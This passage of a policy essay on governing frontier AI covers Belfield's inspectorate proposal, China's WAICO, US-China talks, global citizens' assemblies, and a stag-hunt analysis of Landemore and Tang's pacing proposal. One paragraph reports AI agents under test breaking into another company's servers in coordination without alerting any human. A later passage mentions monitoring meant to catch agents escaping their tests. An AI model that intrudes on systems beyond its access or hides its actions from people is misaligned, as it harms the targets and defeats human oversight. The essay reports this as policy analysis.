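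Belfield replies that the finished model may be intangible, but training it takes enormous buildings full of chips that can be counted. He compares training to enriching uranium, the difficult step that inspectors concentrate on. This is a good argument for checks before and during training, and for strict security afterwards. But an inspectorate could do very little about a dangerous model once copies were in circulation, whereas the IAEA can at least hope to find Iran's missing uranium.

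Better algorithms weaken the comparison further. Physics sets a minimum amount of enriched uranium for a bomb, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take an eighth of that in three years. A developer could then train it well below the threshold without telling anyone.

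How the threshold should change depends on its purpose. Belfield expects it to rise over time, so that it covers only the few largest models. Scholefield and colleagues note that improving algorithms require periodic revision of the threshold. A regulator worried about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, would need to lower it as algorithms improved. That would bring in more and more developers, until inspectors were dealing with universities and start-ups.

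A country cut off from new chips falls behind the frontier, but better algorithms make its old chips more useful. It may still be able to train a model as capable as the ones that worried governments a few years before. Belfield concedes that his scheme would be much less attractive if training came to depend less on compute, or if developers could spread it across many small sites.

Other critics argue that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield hoped that tests of new models would resolve this disagreement. There is far more evidence about the danger now than in 2024, yet at the UN Dialogue in July the American representative talked about adoption and growth. Evidence of danger can also make a government more determined to develop advanced AI first.

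Some critics call the IAEA a failure, while Belfield thinks it has been remarkably successful. The record supports both views. The agency's inspectors have usually been able to report when a government shut them out, but they have needed the help of powerful states to get back in. An AI agency on the same model could probably warn of a secret or reckless training run, which would be useful even if nobody could agree on what to do next.

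### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has already founded an intergovernmental body for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), though it is not an inspectorate. China proposed WAICO in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States, Britain and the members of the EU were not among the founders. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to *Several countries sign the agreement on establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization* (National Business Daily, 2026, in Chinese).

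WAICO had apparently not begun work by the start of December 2026, although President Xi Jinping had spoken in July as if it already existed. It had a headquarters city and many signatories, but treaties like this usually have to be ratified after signing. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China ratified the agreement on 6 November, the first of the then 38 founding members to do so. A few days later, the Chinese government was still describing preparations for full operation.

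According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the organization will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Its practical emphasis is on helping developing countries, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. None of these aims involves inspecting AI developers. Although the agreement also promises a "people-centered approach", the organization's members are states.

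China Economic Review, citing the business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. Guterres does not seem to have objected. He attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him telling the conference that AI could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

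WAICO matters for Belfield's plan because it gives governments that dislike the conditions on American chips an alternative. They could look to China for training, models and eventually hardware. In 2024 Belfield thought China was years, if not decades, from making the most advanced chips without foreign suppliers. American chips provide less leverage as China gets closer to doing so.

### What governments are negotiating

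The United States and China are discussing AI, but not yet inspections. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

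Nuclear arms control also began with modest steps. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not accept inspectors at each other's missile sites until a 1987 treaty. In between, they checked agreements mainly with satellites and other methods that needed no permission. Similar methods could work for the largest data centres, which are visible from space, but satellites cannot show what the chips inside are doing. Governments are also unlikely to have 24 years to agree on inspections for AI.

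Britain wants a broader agreement. Stanciuc reported in September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was offering the country as an honest broker between governments (*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

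Burnham's proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Those checks would be limited by weak tests. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

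Unlike Belfield's agency and WAICO, the G20, a group of large economies, includes both the United States and China. Its declarations aren't binding, and it has no inspectors. A G20 compact could still define what counts as an incident or an independent check, and a later treaty could use those definitions.

Belfield starts with national law because an international agency needs something to check. Burnham reverses that order. Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. If the G20 talks produce only general principles, Britain will have spent a year without an international agreement or a dedicated AI law.

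### The case for national regulators and private auditors

Belfield expects international governance of frontier AI to concern five to ten large companies. If so, a few governments could do most of the regulating without a new world body. A national regulator doesn't have to wait for 190 countries, or for China, to agree before it acts. It can demand documents, impose fines and go to court, and voters can replace the politicians who supervise it.

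Countries without developers of their own can also set conditions for companies that sell to their citizens. Australia is planning six safety duties for frontier companies that want to operate there, and a regulator that could impose large penalties. EconoTimes reports that the government has not set a date for the legislation.

Private bodies could do some of the inspecting. In shipping, private classification societies have long inspected vessels on behalf of governments, and insurers rely on their certificates. Such firms can pay for technical experts more easily than a ministry can, and developers might trust them more with commercial secrets. But the company under inspection usually chooses and pays the inspector. Credit rating agencies had the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave high ratings to many bad mortgage securities. A regulator could remove some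 of the temptation to be lenient by assigning the inspectors and collecting the fees itself.

Scholefield and colleagues summarise the usual reasons for not relying on national rules: the chip supply chain crosses borders, so checking it takes cooperation; the harm also crosses borders; and competing governments may neglect safety. Only the third requires an agreement that includes China. It is also the hardest to address, because a country that regulates its own developers strictly has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

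National regulation seems the better place to start, both for the reason the agency's critics give and for Belfield's, which is that an international agency has nothing to inspect without it. But national regulation would still give most of the world's people no say.

### Where citizens could fit

Citizens have no direct part in Belfield's agency or in WAICO as its founders have described it. Governments would authorise and fund both bodies, and only governments could change their mandates. Belfield writes that the changes AI brings may be "so profound as to require democratic consent", but he expects democratic governments to provide that consent. Trager's certification and the pause treaty also rely on officials and experts.

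There are good reasons to keep the public out of inspections themselves. IAEA inspectors can sometimes visit a site at a day's notice, while assembly members need time to meet and learn about the subject. If an assembly had to approve each visit, a developer would have weeks to hide any violations. Inspectors also see trade secrets and security weaknesses, which are more likely to leak if more people know about them. For the same reasons, an assembly should not be given one of the approvals that a chip might need before starting a training run.

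The agency would also have slower decisions to make, and some of them are not technical, such as how much risk is acceptable and in return for what. An assembly chosen by lottery could meet once a year to consider that question and make recommendations, which the agency's governing board would have to respond to publicly. It could recommend, for example, that no company release a model that gives an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, whatever the commercial benefits. Experts would then translate this into tests and compute thresholds, which need more frequent attention than an annual assembly could give them. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

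The assembly could also review inspections afterwards. The agency would give it a report, without sensitive details, on how many visits inspectors had made, which companies had refused access and how long each problem had lasted. Members could question the head of the agency and publish their conclusions. Preparing the report would take some of the inspectors' time but would not need to delay any visit. Citizens could take part more directly by witnessing inspections, though that raises harder questions about secrecy.

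A pause is the difficult case, because it is both urgent and political. The agency could order one immediately for, say, 60 days. During that time, an assembly that had already received its general training would hear from the developer and the inspectors, then advise the board on whether to extend the pause. Companies and their governments would be pressing hard for a restart by then, and a public recommendation would make it more awkward for the board to give in quietly. But some of the evidence would be secret, and the board would have to either trust the assembly's 100 members with it or ask them to judge without it.

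## Global citizens' assemblies on climate and genome editing

Plans to involve citizens in AI governance usually assume that people who share no language can discuss a technical subject and agree on something useful. Organisers have tested this twice, in online assemblies whose members were drawn by lottery from around the world. The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis met in late 2021, around COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Its successor met in early 2026 to discuss food and climate, with support from Brazil, the host of COP30. A plan for a similar assembly on genome editing has led only to national trials of the format.

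The best evidence on the 2021 assembly is *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation by 16 researchers. They were not fully independent, since Nicole Curato chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees and Curato's university was a founding partner. An outside assessment of a complaint about this found no case to answer, and their findings are still quite critical. They interviewed 13 members and deliberately chose people in difficult circumstances, so they learned more about the obstacles than about members with a quiet room and good broadband.

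### Choosing 100 people from a map

The organisers had no register of the world's population to draw from, so they began with places.

1. In July 2021 a computer program picked 100 points on the world map, favouring places where more people live. China and India had 18 points each and the United States five. The points fell in 49 countries.
2. The organisers looked for a "community host" near each point, usually a local organisation.
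3. Each host recruited a handful of candidates living within 200 kilometres, which made a pool of 675 people.
4. A second lottery chose one candidate for each point, so that the group resembled the world in age, gender, education and opinion on whether climate change is a global crisis.

This produced 99 members, one short of the target. About a third had never gone to school or had left before the age of 12. People with so little schooling rarely attend UN conferences. But the location lottery did not select Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, which are among the places that climate change threatens most.

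Recruitment by the hosts was the weakest part of the process. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a member, yet some members described their hosts as friends or had worked with them. Pandemic lockdowns often prevented hosts from knocking on doors. In authoritarian countries, hosts found it difficult to approach strangers about a political event, and one host in Latin America refused to recruit in the street for fear of crime. People who already knew someone at a local organisation therefore had a better chance of a seat, and quotas for age and schooling could not correct for that.

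### Working across languages

Members met for 68 hours over about 12 weeks. They did most of their work in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker, and the whole assembly met on Saturdays. The members spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% of them needed a translator. English was the common language, so a remark in Arabic, for example, was translated into English and then into Portuguese.

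The translation was uneven. Some members told long stories that their translators had to condense into one sentence. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed that a man translating for a woman was giving opinions she had not expressed. Few others in a mixed group could have caught this. Several members also told Curato and colleagues that English speakers seemed more confident and tended to dominate.

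Technology and time caused as much trouble as language. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and translator, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. A member in a Central African conflict zone asked the translator to come to their home because of a curfew. Every member was due $600, but some had to spend it on equipment or a safe place to log in, and a few did not receive their full payment.

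The hosts kept many of these people involved by lending them tablets, texting them live translations and explaining the expert videos beforehand. One host bought a member new clothes to wear on camera. Of the 99 members, 98 stayed to the end, according to the organisers' own report (Global Assembly, 2022). This is strong evidence that such an assembly is possible, though this one depended on a helper for nearly every member.

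The project raised $972,535, mostly from charitable foundations, with £100,000 from the Scottish Government. That comes to a little under $10,000 per member, although the money also paid for other activities. One was a programme of community assemblies where about 1,300 people in at least 41 countries used the same materials for three to eight hours. The organisers had wanted $1.2 million and gave priority to the main assembly when they fell short.

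### The redesign for 2026

The second assembly kept the map lottery, the local hosts and the online meetings. The lottery took place in September 2025, two months before COP30, and the members met from 17 January to 14 March 2026. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes 14 sessions of three hours each.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 99, from 49 countries | 105, from about 60 countries and territories |
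| **Location lottery** | Favoured populous places | Also favoured places that climate change threatens |
| **Subject** | The climate and ecological crisis as a whole | How to feed everyone while tackling climate change |
| **Time** | 68 hours | 42 hours |
| **Result** | A declaration with seven points | 22 calls to action |
| **Funding** | Foundations, the Scottish Government and a few individuals | Six foundations |
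| **Official support** | Endorsements and speaking slots at COP26 | Backing from Brazil's COP30 presidency |

Several of the changes match the advice of the evaluators, who had suggested a narrower question and more members from the places most at risk. The evaluators had also complained that members in 2021 rarely discussed trade-offs. In 2026 the members had to consider who would gain and lose from each approach and how to limit the harm, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*.

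The expert advice may also have been more varied in 2026 than in 2021. The evaluators found that the 2021 advisers mostly favoured solutions within the existing economic system. The 2026 advisers included a strategist from the agricultural company Bayer and the coordinator of the Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa, who would probably disagree on many issues. Global Citizens' Assembly's *A global network driving citizen-led governance* lists them, along with a separate group that advised on methods. That group included a member, a regional organiser and an evaluator of the 2021 assembly.

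The cut in hours is harder to explain. The evaluators had found that members in 2021 had too little time to work out the consequences of their proposals, yet the new assembly had 38% fewer hours. A narrower subject may have made up for some of the difference.

Both assemblies relied heavily on funders that want stronger climate policy, including the European Climate Foundation. Its head, Laurence Tubiana, was also COP30's special envoy for Europe. She and the Iswe Foundation, which convened the 2026 assembly, first proposed the official Citizens' Track on climate. The funders of the 2021 assembly agreed to have no influence over it, and there is no sign that they broke this promise. People who distrust climate policy could still reasonably ask who chose the question. An assembly on AI that took most of its money from AI companies, or from campaigners for a pause, would face the same suspicion.

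### What the members learned

The 2021 assembly's clearest success was its members' learning. The share who said they were very interested in the climate and ecological crisis rose from 53% to 69%, and the share with little or no interest in politics fell from 49% to 29%. In the final survey, 97% called the experience valuable. Some members took up activism at home, and one changed careers to work for an environmental organisation.

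These figures probably make the assembly look a little better than it was. Only about 70% of members completed the final survey. The questions were in English, so hosts translated them for roughly 60% of the members, who might not have wanted to complain through someone who had helped them for months. The figures also reflect interest and satisfaction rather than knowledge, which is harder to measure.

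Curato and colleagues found much more learning than deliberation. Many members treated the assembly as a school, with facilitators as teachers and experts as the authorities. Experts gave much of their testimony in recorded videos, so members could not question them on the spot. One member from Central Africa said they trusted only the experts and facilitators, and would not accept anything their fellow members told them.

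Politeness also limited discussion. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to talk about a Chinese-owned coal power station on their island but kept quiet because the group included a Chinese member. Part of the purpose of a global assembly is to discuss such conflicts openly. Members of an assembly on AI might be just as reluctant to criticise American or Chinese companies in front of people from those countries.

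The 2026 organisers report that support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly, including among people from livestock-farming communities. The figure comes from *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), a Democracy Without Borders article by Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, who also co-wrote the white paper for the Citizens' Track on AI. Wilson says nobody engineered the shift and attributes it to time and evidence. He may be right, but the choice of evidence or group pressure could have had a similar effect. Organisers could test this by giving the same materials to a comparison group that does not meet.

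### The quality of the proposals

The 2021 assembly wrote a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth. Its seven points ask governments to:

- affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty
- divide responsibility according to each country's and company's means and past contribution to the problem
- let people at all levels take part in climate decisions, especially those from the countries most affected
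- add a right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights
- protect nature in law against ecocide, meaning its severe destruction
- teach climate change in schools and through social media
- support poorer people and countries through a gradual change in energy supply

Most of the declaration is sensible, but very little of it is new. The evaluators thought it close to positions that environmental groups and vulnerable countries already held. They also observed discussions of ecocide, one of the subjects the groups explored most fully. Members defended a law against ecocide on grounds of fairness, but did not closely examine how it would work or whether it would be effective.

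The organisers' choices explain some of the vagueness. The assembly's question was how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way". The expert committee kept it broad on purpose because some members thought citizens could offer moral guidance but not detailed policy. The 2026 assembly is some evidence against that view. It called for at least three quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practice instead of output, and for real penalties for companies and governments that profit from clearing forests. The subsidy proposal is specific enough for a finance ministry to estimate its cost.

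Although the 2021 assembly's members were selected to match the world's population, their discussions also left out much of the disagreement found in that population. At recruitment, 32% of the members said climate change was not a global crisis, yet climate denial did not feature in the discussions that the evaluators analysed. Some of these members may have changed their minds or kept quiet, and others had probably known too little to answer the recruiters' question. Radical criticism of economic growth was missing too, probably because the experts had decided to concentrate on the next five years.

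This makes the 2026 votes hard to interpret. Every call to action had at least 85% support, a level of agreement that Wilson calls almost unheard of in many other settings. The members may have found proposals that people in very different circumstances can accept. They may also have been as polite as their predecessors, since one would expect 105 people from around the world to have some disagreement about meat. No independent evaluation of the 2026 assembly seems to have appeared yet.

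### Influence on COP26 and COP31

Nobody in authority commissioned the 2021 assembly, and no government promised to respond to it. António Guterres and Alok Sharma, the British minister who presided over COP26, endorsed it. The organisers secured speaking slots at five events for accredited participants and two for the public. At one of the public events, on 1 November 2021, members read from a draft of the declaration by video link. They approved the final text on 18 December, five weeks after COP26 ended.

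Curato and colleagues found little evidence of influence on global climate policy. Some organisers had expected institutions to ignore the recommendations and hoped that publicity would create pressure from outside. But the assembly received little publicity. The evaluators found 56 online articles in English, mostly about the assembly itself. The organisers also lacked contacts and experience in climate diplomacy, and one described the team as "governance people, not climate people".

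Many members had expected more. After watching COP26, most did not feel that world leaders had addressed the issues that mattered to them and their communities. One member asked the evaluators whether it would change anything.

The 2026 assembly was better connected to the negotiations. Brazil's presidency formally launched the climate Citizens' Track at COP30 in November 2025, according to the Global Commons Alliance. The press release *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* gives a target of more than 100,000 participants in 30 countries for the first cycle and a million by 2028. The Global Citizens' Assembly's launch notice, *People in the Lead*, said the presidency would invite the assembly to report back at the UN climate talks in Bonn and at COP31.

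The Brazilian presidency's invitation would give the assembly a link to the climate negotiations, but a weak one. The assembly first met two months after COP30, so it could not affect the negotiations there. Brazil's presidency ended when COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey. The invitation also gave members a hearing without obliging governments to answer them.

In June 2026 the organisers shared the 22 calls with policymakers, scientists and journalists at London Climate Action Week. COP31 ended in November without agreement on a planned pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). No government or UN body appears to have published a formal response to the calls by then, though officials may have read and used them. In a video from Global Citizens' Assembly, Túlio Andrade, a senior COP30 official, recommended citizens' assemblies as a model for climate action, though changing national policies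 such as farm subsidies is much harder than endorsing the method.

The assembly may have had more effect in Uganda. Anna Mbabazi, a dairy farmer and member of the 2026 assembly, took the discussion to her village, where neighbours continued it in a community assembly.

### The genome editing proposal

Governments had been negotiating on climate for decades before the Global Assembly met, which left citizens little room to shape the outcome. In 2020 the political theorist John Dryzek and 24 colleagues proposed in *Science* a global citizens' assembly on a newer subject, genome editing, which means making targeted changes to the DNA of a living thing. Two years earlier the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had caused an outcry by announcing the birth of the first babies from edited embryos.

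Dryzek and colleagues argued that national rules were patchy and that researchers could take work banned in one country to another with weak regulation, a practice they called "ethics dumping". They also compared genome editing to human rights. It could affect what it means to be human, so they thought it should concern everybody, wherever the laboratory is. Since there was still no settled system of global rules, citizens could help to shape one as it formed.

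The proposed global assembly on genome editing would have at least 100 members, none of them scientists or campaigners on the subject. It would follow deliberations in individual countries. Scientific bodies had already called for broad public agreement before anyone edited human embryos for reproduction, but nobody had a good way to find out whether such agreement existed. A survey would mostly collect first impressions, because few people know much about the subject.

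Australia held a citizens' jury on genome editing in 2021, and a British jury discussed the editing of human embryos in 2022. A majority of the British jurors wanted the government to consider changing the law to allow it for serious genetic conditions. All the British jurors had personal or family experience of such conditions, so they were well placed to judge what was at stake but did not represent the general public. The global assembly on genome editing does not appear to have met. The juries' work suggests that ordinary people can handle the science and ethics of a new technology, but the jurors did not have to work through translators or settle differences between countries.

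### We, the Internet

In 2020 the French organisation Missions Publiques ran We, the Internet, which brought together about 5,500 people in some 80 countries for discussions lasting around a day. Local partners recruited groups that were meant to be diverse. The groups used the same materials to discuss subjects such as disinformation, personal data and AI, and then answered the same questions.

Most participants talked to people from their own country in a shared language. This avoided many of the Global Assembly's translation problems and let far more people take part. But participants in Germany, for example, did not have to persuade those in India or negotiate a joint text with them. So although the dialogues are good evidence that people in many countries can discuss technology policy at home, they only weakly support the idea that people could agree on it across countries. The one-day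 format also left little time to learn about AI and question experts.

The organisers took the results to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting that, like the Global Dialogue on AI, cannot make rules.

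## A global citizens' assembly to set the pace of frontier AI

The global climate assemblies advised governments that had been negotiating for decades. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) think a citizens' assembly could serve a different purpose, helping AI companies and governments that distrust one another to slow down together. They want the assembly to reflect humanity's diversity and to be independent of both the companies and national governments. Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first minister of digital affairs.

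### The calls to slow down

Their essay came out on 23 September 2026, after a summer of warnings from inside the industry. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of agents worked together, and none tried to alert a human (Tang, 2026, *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*). Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international cooperation on how fast AI improves itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed "for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

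On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models. He promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to the company's systems, much like an employee's. Within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI developer, replied "Dario is right" but made no commitment.

The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, rarely agree, but both called for stronger oversight of AI at an event named the Pro-Human Assembly, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States was ahead of China.

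These people do not all want the same thing, and Tang's demand is much narrower than a general pause. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records a Japanese television interview in which Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. In Tang's view, translation software is known to be safe and should keep accelerating. Tang would take computing power only from the forms of AI that people understand even less than rockets, and give it to the safe uses.

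### Two races, one inside the other

Landemore and Tang explain why the lab leaders cannot simply do what they say they want.

1. A lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.
2. Binding American rules could slow all the American labs at once, but labs and officials object that China would then win.
3. Washington and Beijing each fear that their own restraint would hand the other a strategic advantage.
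4. All of them would still do better with a shared slowdown than with a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader.
5. What they lack is assurance that the others will hold back too. It takes verification, and a witness whom every side finds credible.

The second step connects the two races. If governments ended the international race, the American labs would lose their best argument against rules at home.

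Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so only an outside power that punishes defectors can produce cooperation. In a stag hunt, named after a parable of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. All of them would rather share the stag, so a hunter who trusts the others to stay will stay too.

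### The stag hunt in numbers

Suppose two labs each choose whether to pace, meaning to slow down to a speed they can make safe, or to race. These are the payoffs to the first lab, and the second lab's are the mirror image:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 3 | 2 |

If the lab thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better only when *p* is above two thirds. A lab that gives its rival a 60% chance of pacing should race, even though both labs would be better off if both paced.

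If the value of a lead rises from 3 to 5, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then gives the lab 5 rather than 4 if its rival paces, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival races, so the lab would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. While a lead is worth between 3 and 4, the game remains a stag hunt, but pacing requires more trust as that value rises. The lab has to be 80% sure that its rival will pace when a lead is worth 3.5, and about 95% sure when it is worth 3.9.

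Landemore and Tang's argument therefore depends on how much the rivals value a lead, which may differ greatly between them. Suppose winning safely is worth 6 and causing a catastrophe is worth −20. Someone who thinks the winner has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should value the lead at 3.4 and prefer a shared slowdown. At a 5% chance, the lead is worth 4.7 and racing is always the better choice. Evan Hubinger, who does safety research at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Trump's remark about winning suggests he puts the risk much lower.

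One such player is enough to prevent cooperation. If Washington values a lead at 5, it races. Beijing then gets 0 if it holds back and 2 if it races, so it races too, even if it would have preferred that both hold back.

Pacing also gets harder as the number of labs grows, because in Rousseau's hunt a single deserter loses the stag for everybody. If each of five labs is 90% likely to pace, the chance that a given lab's four rivals all do so is about 66%, just below the two-thirds it needs. Probably more than five labs matter once the Chinese ones are included.

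### Why promises are not enough

The September pledges may not provide the assurance that they seem to offer and that a stag hunt needs. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1990 that talk can be worthless in games with payoffs like these. A lab that secretly plans to race gets 3 if its rival paces and only 2 if its rival races. It therefore wants its rival to slow down, and will promise to slow down too, whether or not it means to. In the stag hunt parable, a hunter who deserts gets the same hare whatever the others do, so he has no reason to lie.

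Besides building trust, verification makes cheating less rewarding, and this is probably the best argument for the proposal. In the earlier case where a lead is worth 5, imagine that inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to start racing again, which leaves both with 2. Cheating on a lab that paces is then worth 3.5 on average, less than the 4 from pacing together, and the cheated lab gets 1 on average instead of 0. The game is a stag hunt again, and each lab needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will pace, as before. If inspectors catch cheats 80% of the time, each lab needs to be only 22% sure. Good inspection could therefore make a slowdown possible even between rivals who badly want to win.

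The weak point is detecting violations early enough for the other side to respond. If inspectors find a hidden training run only after the model is finished, the other side has already lost the race. Counting chips and auditing large training runs would give the earliest warning, but neither would reliably reveal a better algorithm.

Landemore and Tang say the way out is assurance, "not coercion". Tang's post of 15 September leans further towards coercion. It compares AI to the hole in the ozone layer, which companies did little about until the Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a date for phasing out the chemicals responsible. Tang concludes that breaking the deadlock takes shared rules as well as each company's conscience. The protocol also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, which made staying outside, the equivalent of hunting the hare in the game, less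 profitable.

### What the evaluators would supply and the assembly decide

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could report whether a lab is keeping to its pace. Landemore and Tang object that the labs engage these evaluators and also define the level of risk against which the evaluators judge them. This arrangement gives rival companies little reason to be reassured and rival governments even less.

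An assembly could help most with the second fault. Somebody has to decide what pace is safe, and that depends partly on how much danger people will accept in return for benefits such as faster medical research. Suppose the assembly decided that no lab should train a more capable model until the lab's monitoring reliably caught agents breaking out of their tests. Evaluators would turn "reliably" into a figure, perhaps 99 attempts out of 100, and measure each lab against it. They would publish which labs had met the figure, and the assembly could object if it thought the figure was too lenient.

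Polls alone cannot determine how fast frontier AI should move. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, and an answer of "too fast" does not show what speed a person would accept or what they would give up for it. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, the introduction to an interview with Tang, Frazier (2026) similarly treats polls as only a broad indication of how the public might judge different proposals.

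A committee of scientists or a joint American and Chinese commission could also set a standard. The argument for using citizens is that they bear the risk and have no stake in which lab is ahead. If every lab is willing to slow down but each proposes a different limit, a widely publicised recommendation from a neutral body also gives them one limit to converge on. As the economist Thomas Schelling observed, people who want to coordinate but could do so in many ways often settle on whichever option stands out.

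It is harder to see the assembly as a witness, because a hundred people chosen by lottery would know only what the evaluators told them about the inside of a data centre. If Beijing distrusts American evaluators, it is unlikely to trust their report more because a teacher from Lagos and a farmer from Peru have read it. The assembly could appoint evaluators from several countries, which would also deal with the first fault, but they would still need governments' permission to enter the buildings.

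### Would Washington or Beijing listen?

An assembly would help an American president who wanted to slow frontier AI. It would show that people elsewhere, including in China, wanted the same, and it would make the decision look less like a favour to the leading companies. The polls and the odd alliance of Sanders and Bannon suggest that slowing down would win votes. But a president who did not want to slow down could easily dismiss the assembly. If seats followed population, Americans would hold four or five out of a hundred, and few American politicians would want to defend giving the other members a say in how fast American companies may work.

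Chinese leaders face no competitive election, so public opinion would put less direct pressure on them. They would also have a say in whether people in China could take part. People in China were able to join the 2021 climate assembly, but a member who criticised the government's AI programme would take a greater personal risk than one who discussed climate change. Beijing also regards Taiwan as part of China and would hardly see a plan by Taiwan's cyber ambassador as neutral.

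A shared slowdown could help or hurt China, depending on what was limited. The United States has far more computing power, so a limit on only the most advanced models would give China time to catch up. A limit that froze everyone at their current level would preserve the American lead. The assembly would therefore have to choose a rule that either the American or the Chinese government disliked.

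Trump and Xi have at least begun to discuss AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their September meeting. An assembly could send its conclusions to the bilateral dialogue that came out of that meeting, but neither government has offered to receive them.

Pressure on governments might have to come from people outside the assembly. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) wanted an institution that would "activate" and educate millions of people about AI, not just its members. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on lotteries and deliberation, and should look instead at enduring publics and how they shape what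 people do together. An assembly on the pace of AI would disband after a few weeks, but politicians know that parties, unions and campaign groups would still be there when a government decided whether to keep its word.

### The 2023 plan and the shortage of time

In 2023, when the matter seemed less urgent, Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already proposed one global assembly and several local ones in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. The global assembly would agree on limits for AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. The local assemblies would turn these into policies that suited their own laws and politics. Online consultations would bring in many more people.

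Their model was the Conference on the Future of Europe of 2021–22, which combined four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens with national panels and a multilingual website. The website drew 5 million visitors, and 700,000 people took part in events. The EU's institutions set up the conference and promised to follow up on its results, whereas a global assembly has no equivalent sponsor.

In the 2023 proposal, the United Nations was expected to commission the assembly because it seemed the most likely source of legitimacy. Leaders in AI and participatory democracy, among others, would design and run the assembly, and its governing body would include former members of citizens' assemblies from rich and poor countries. The 2026 proposal requires independence from the labs. The change makes sense if the assembly is meant to reassure the labs' rivals, who would not want Anthropic or OpenAI to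 help design it.

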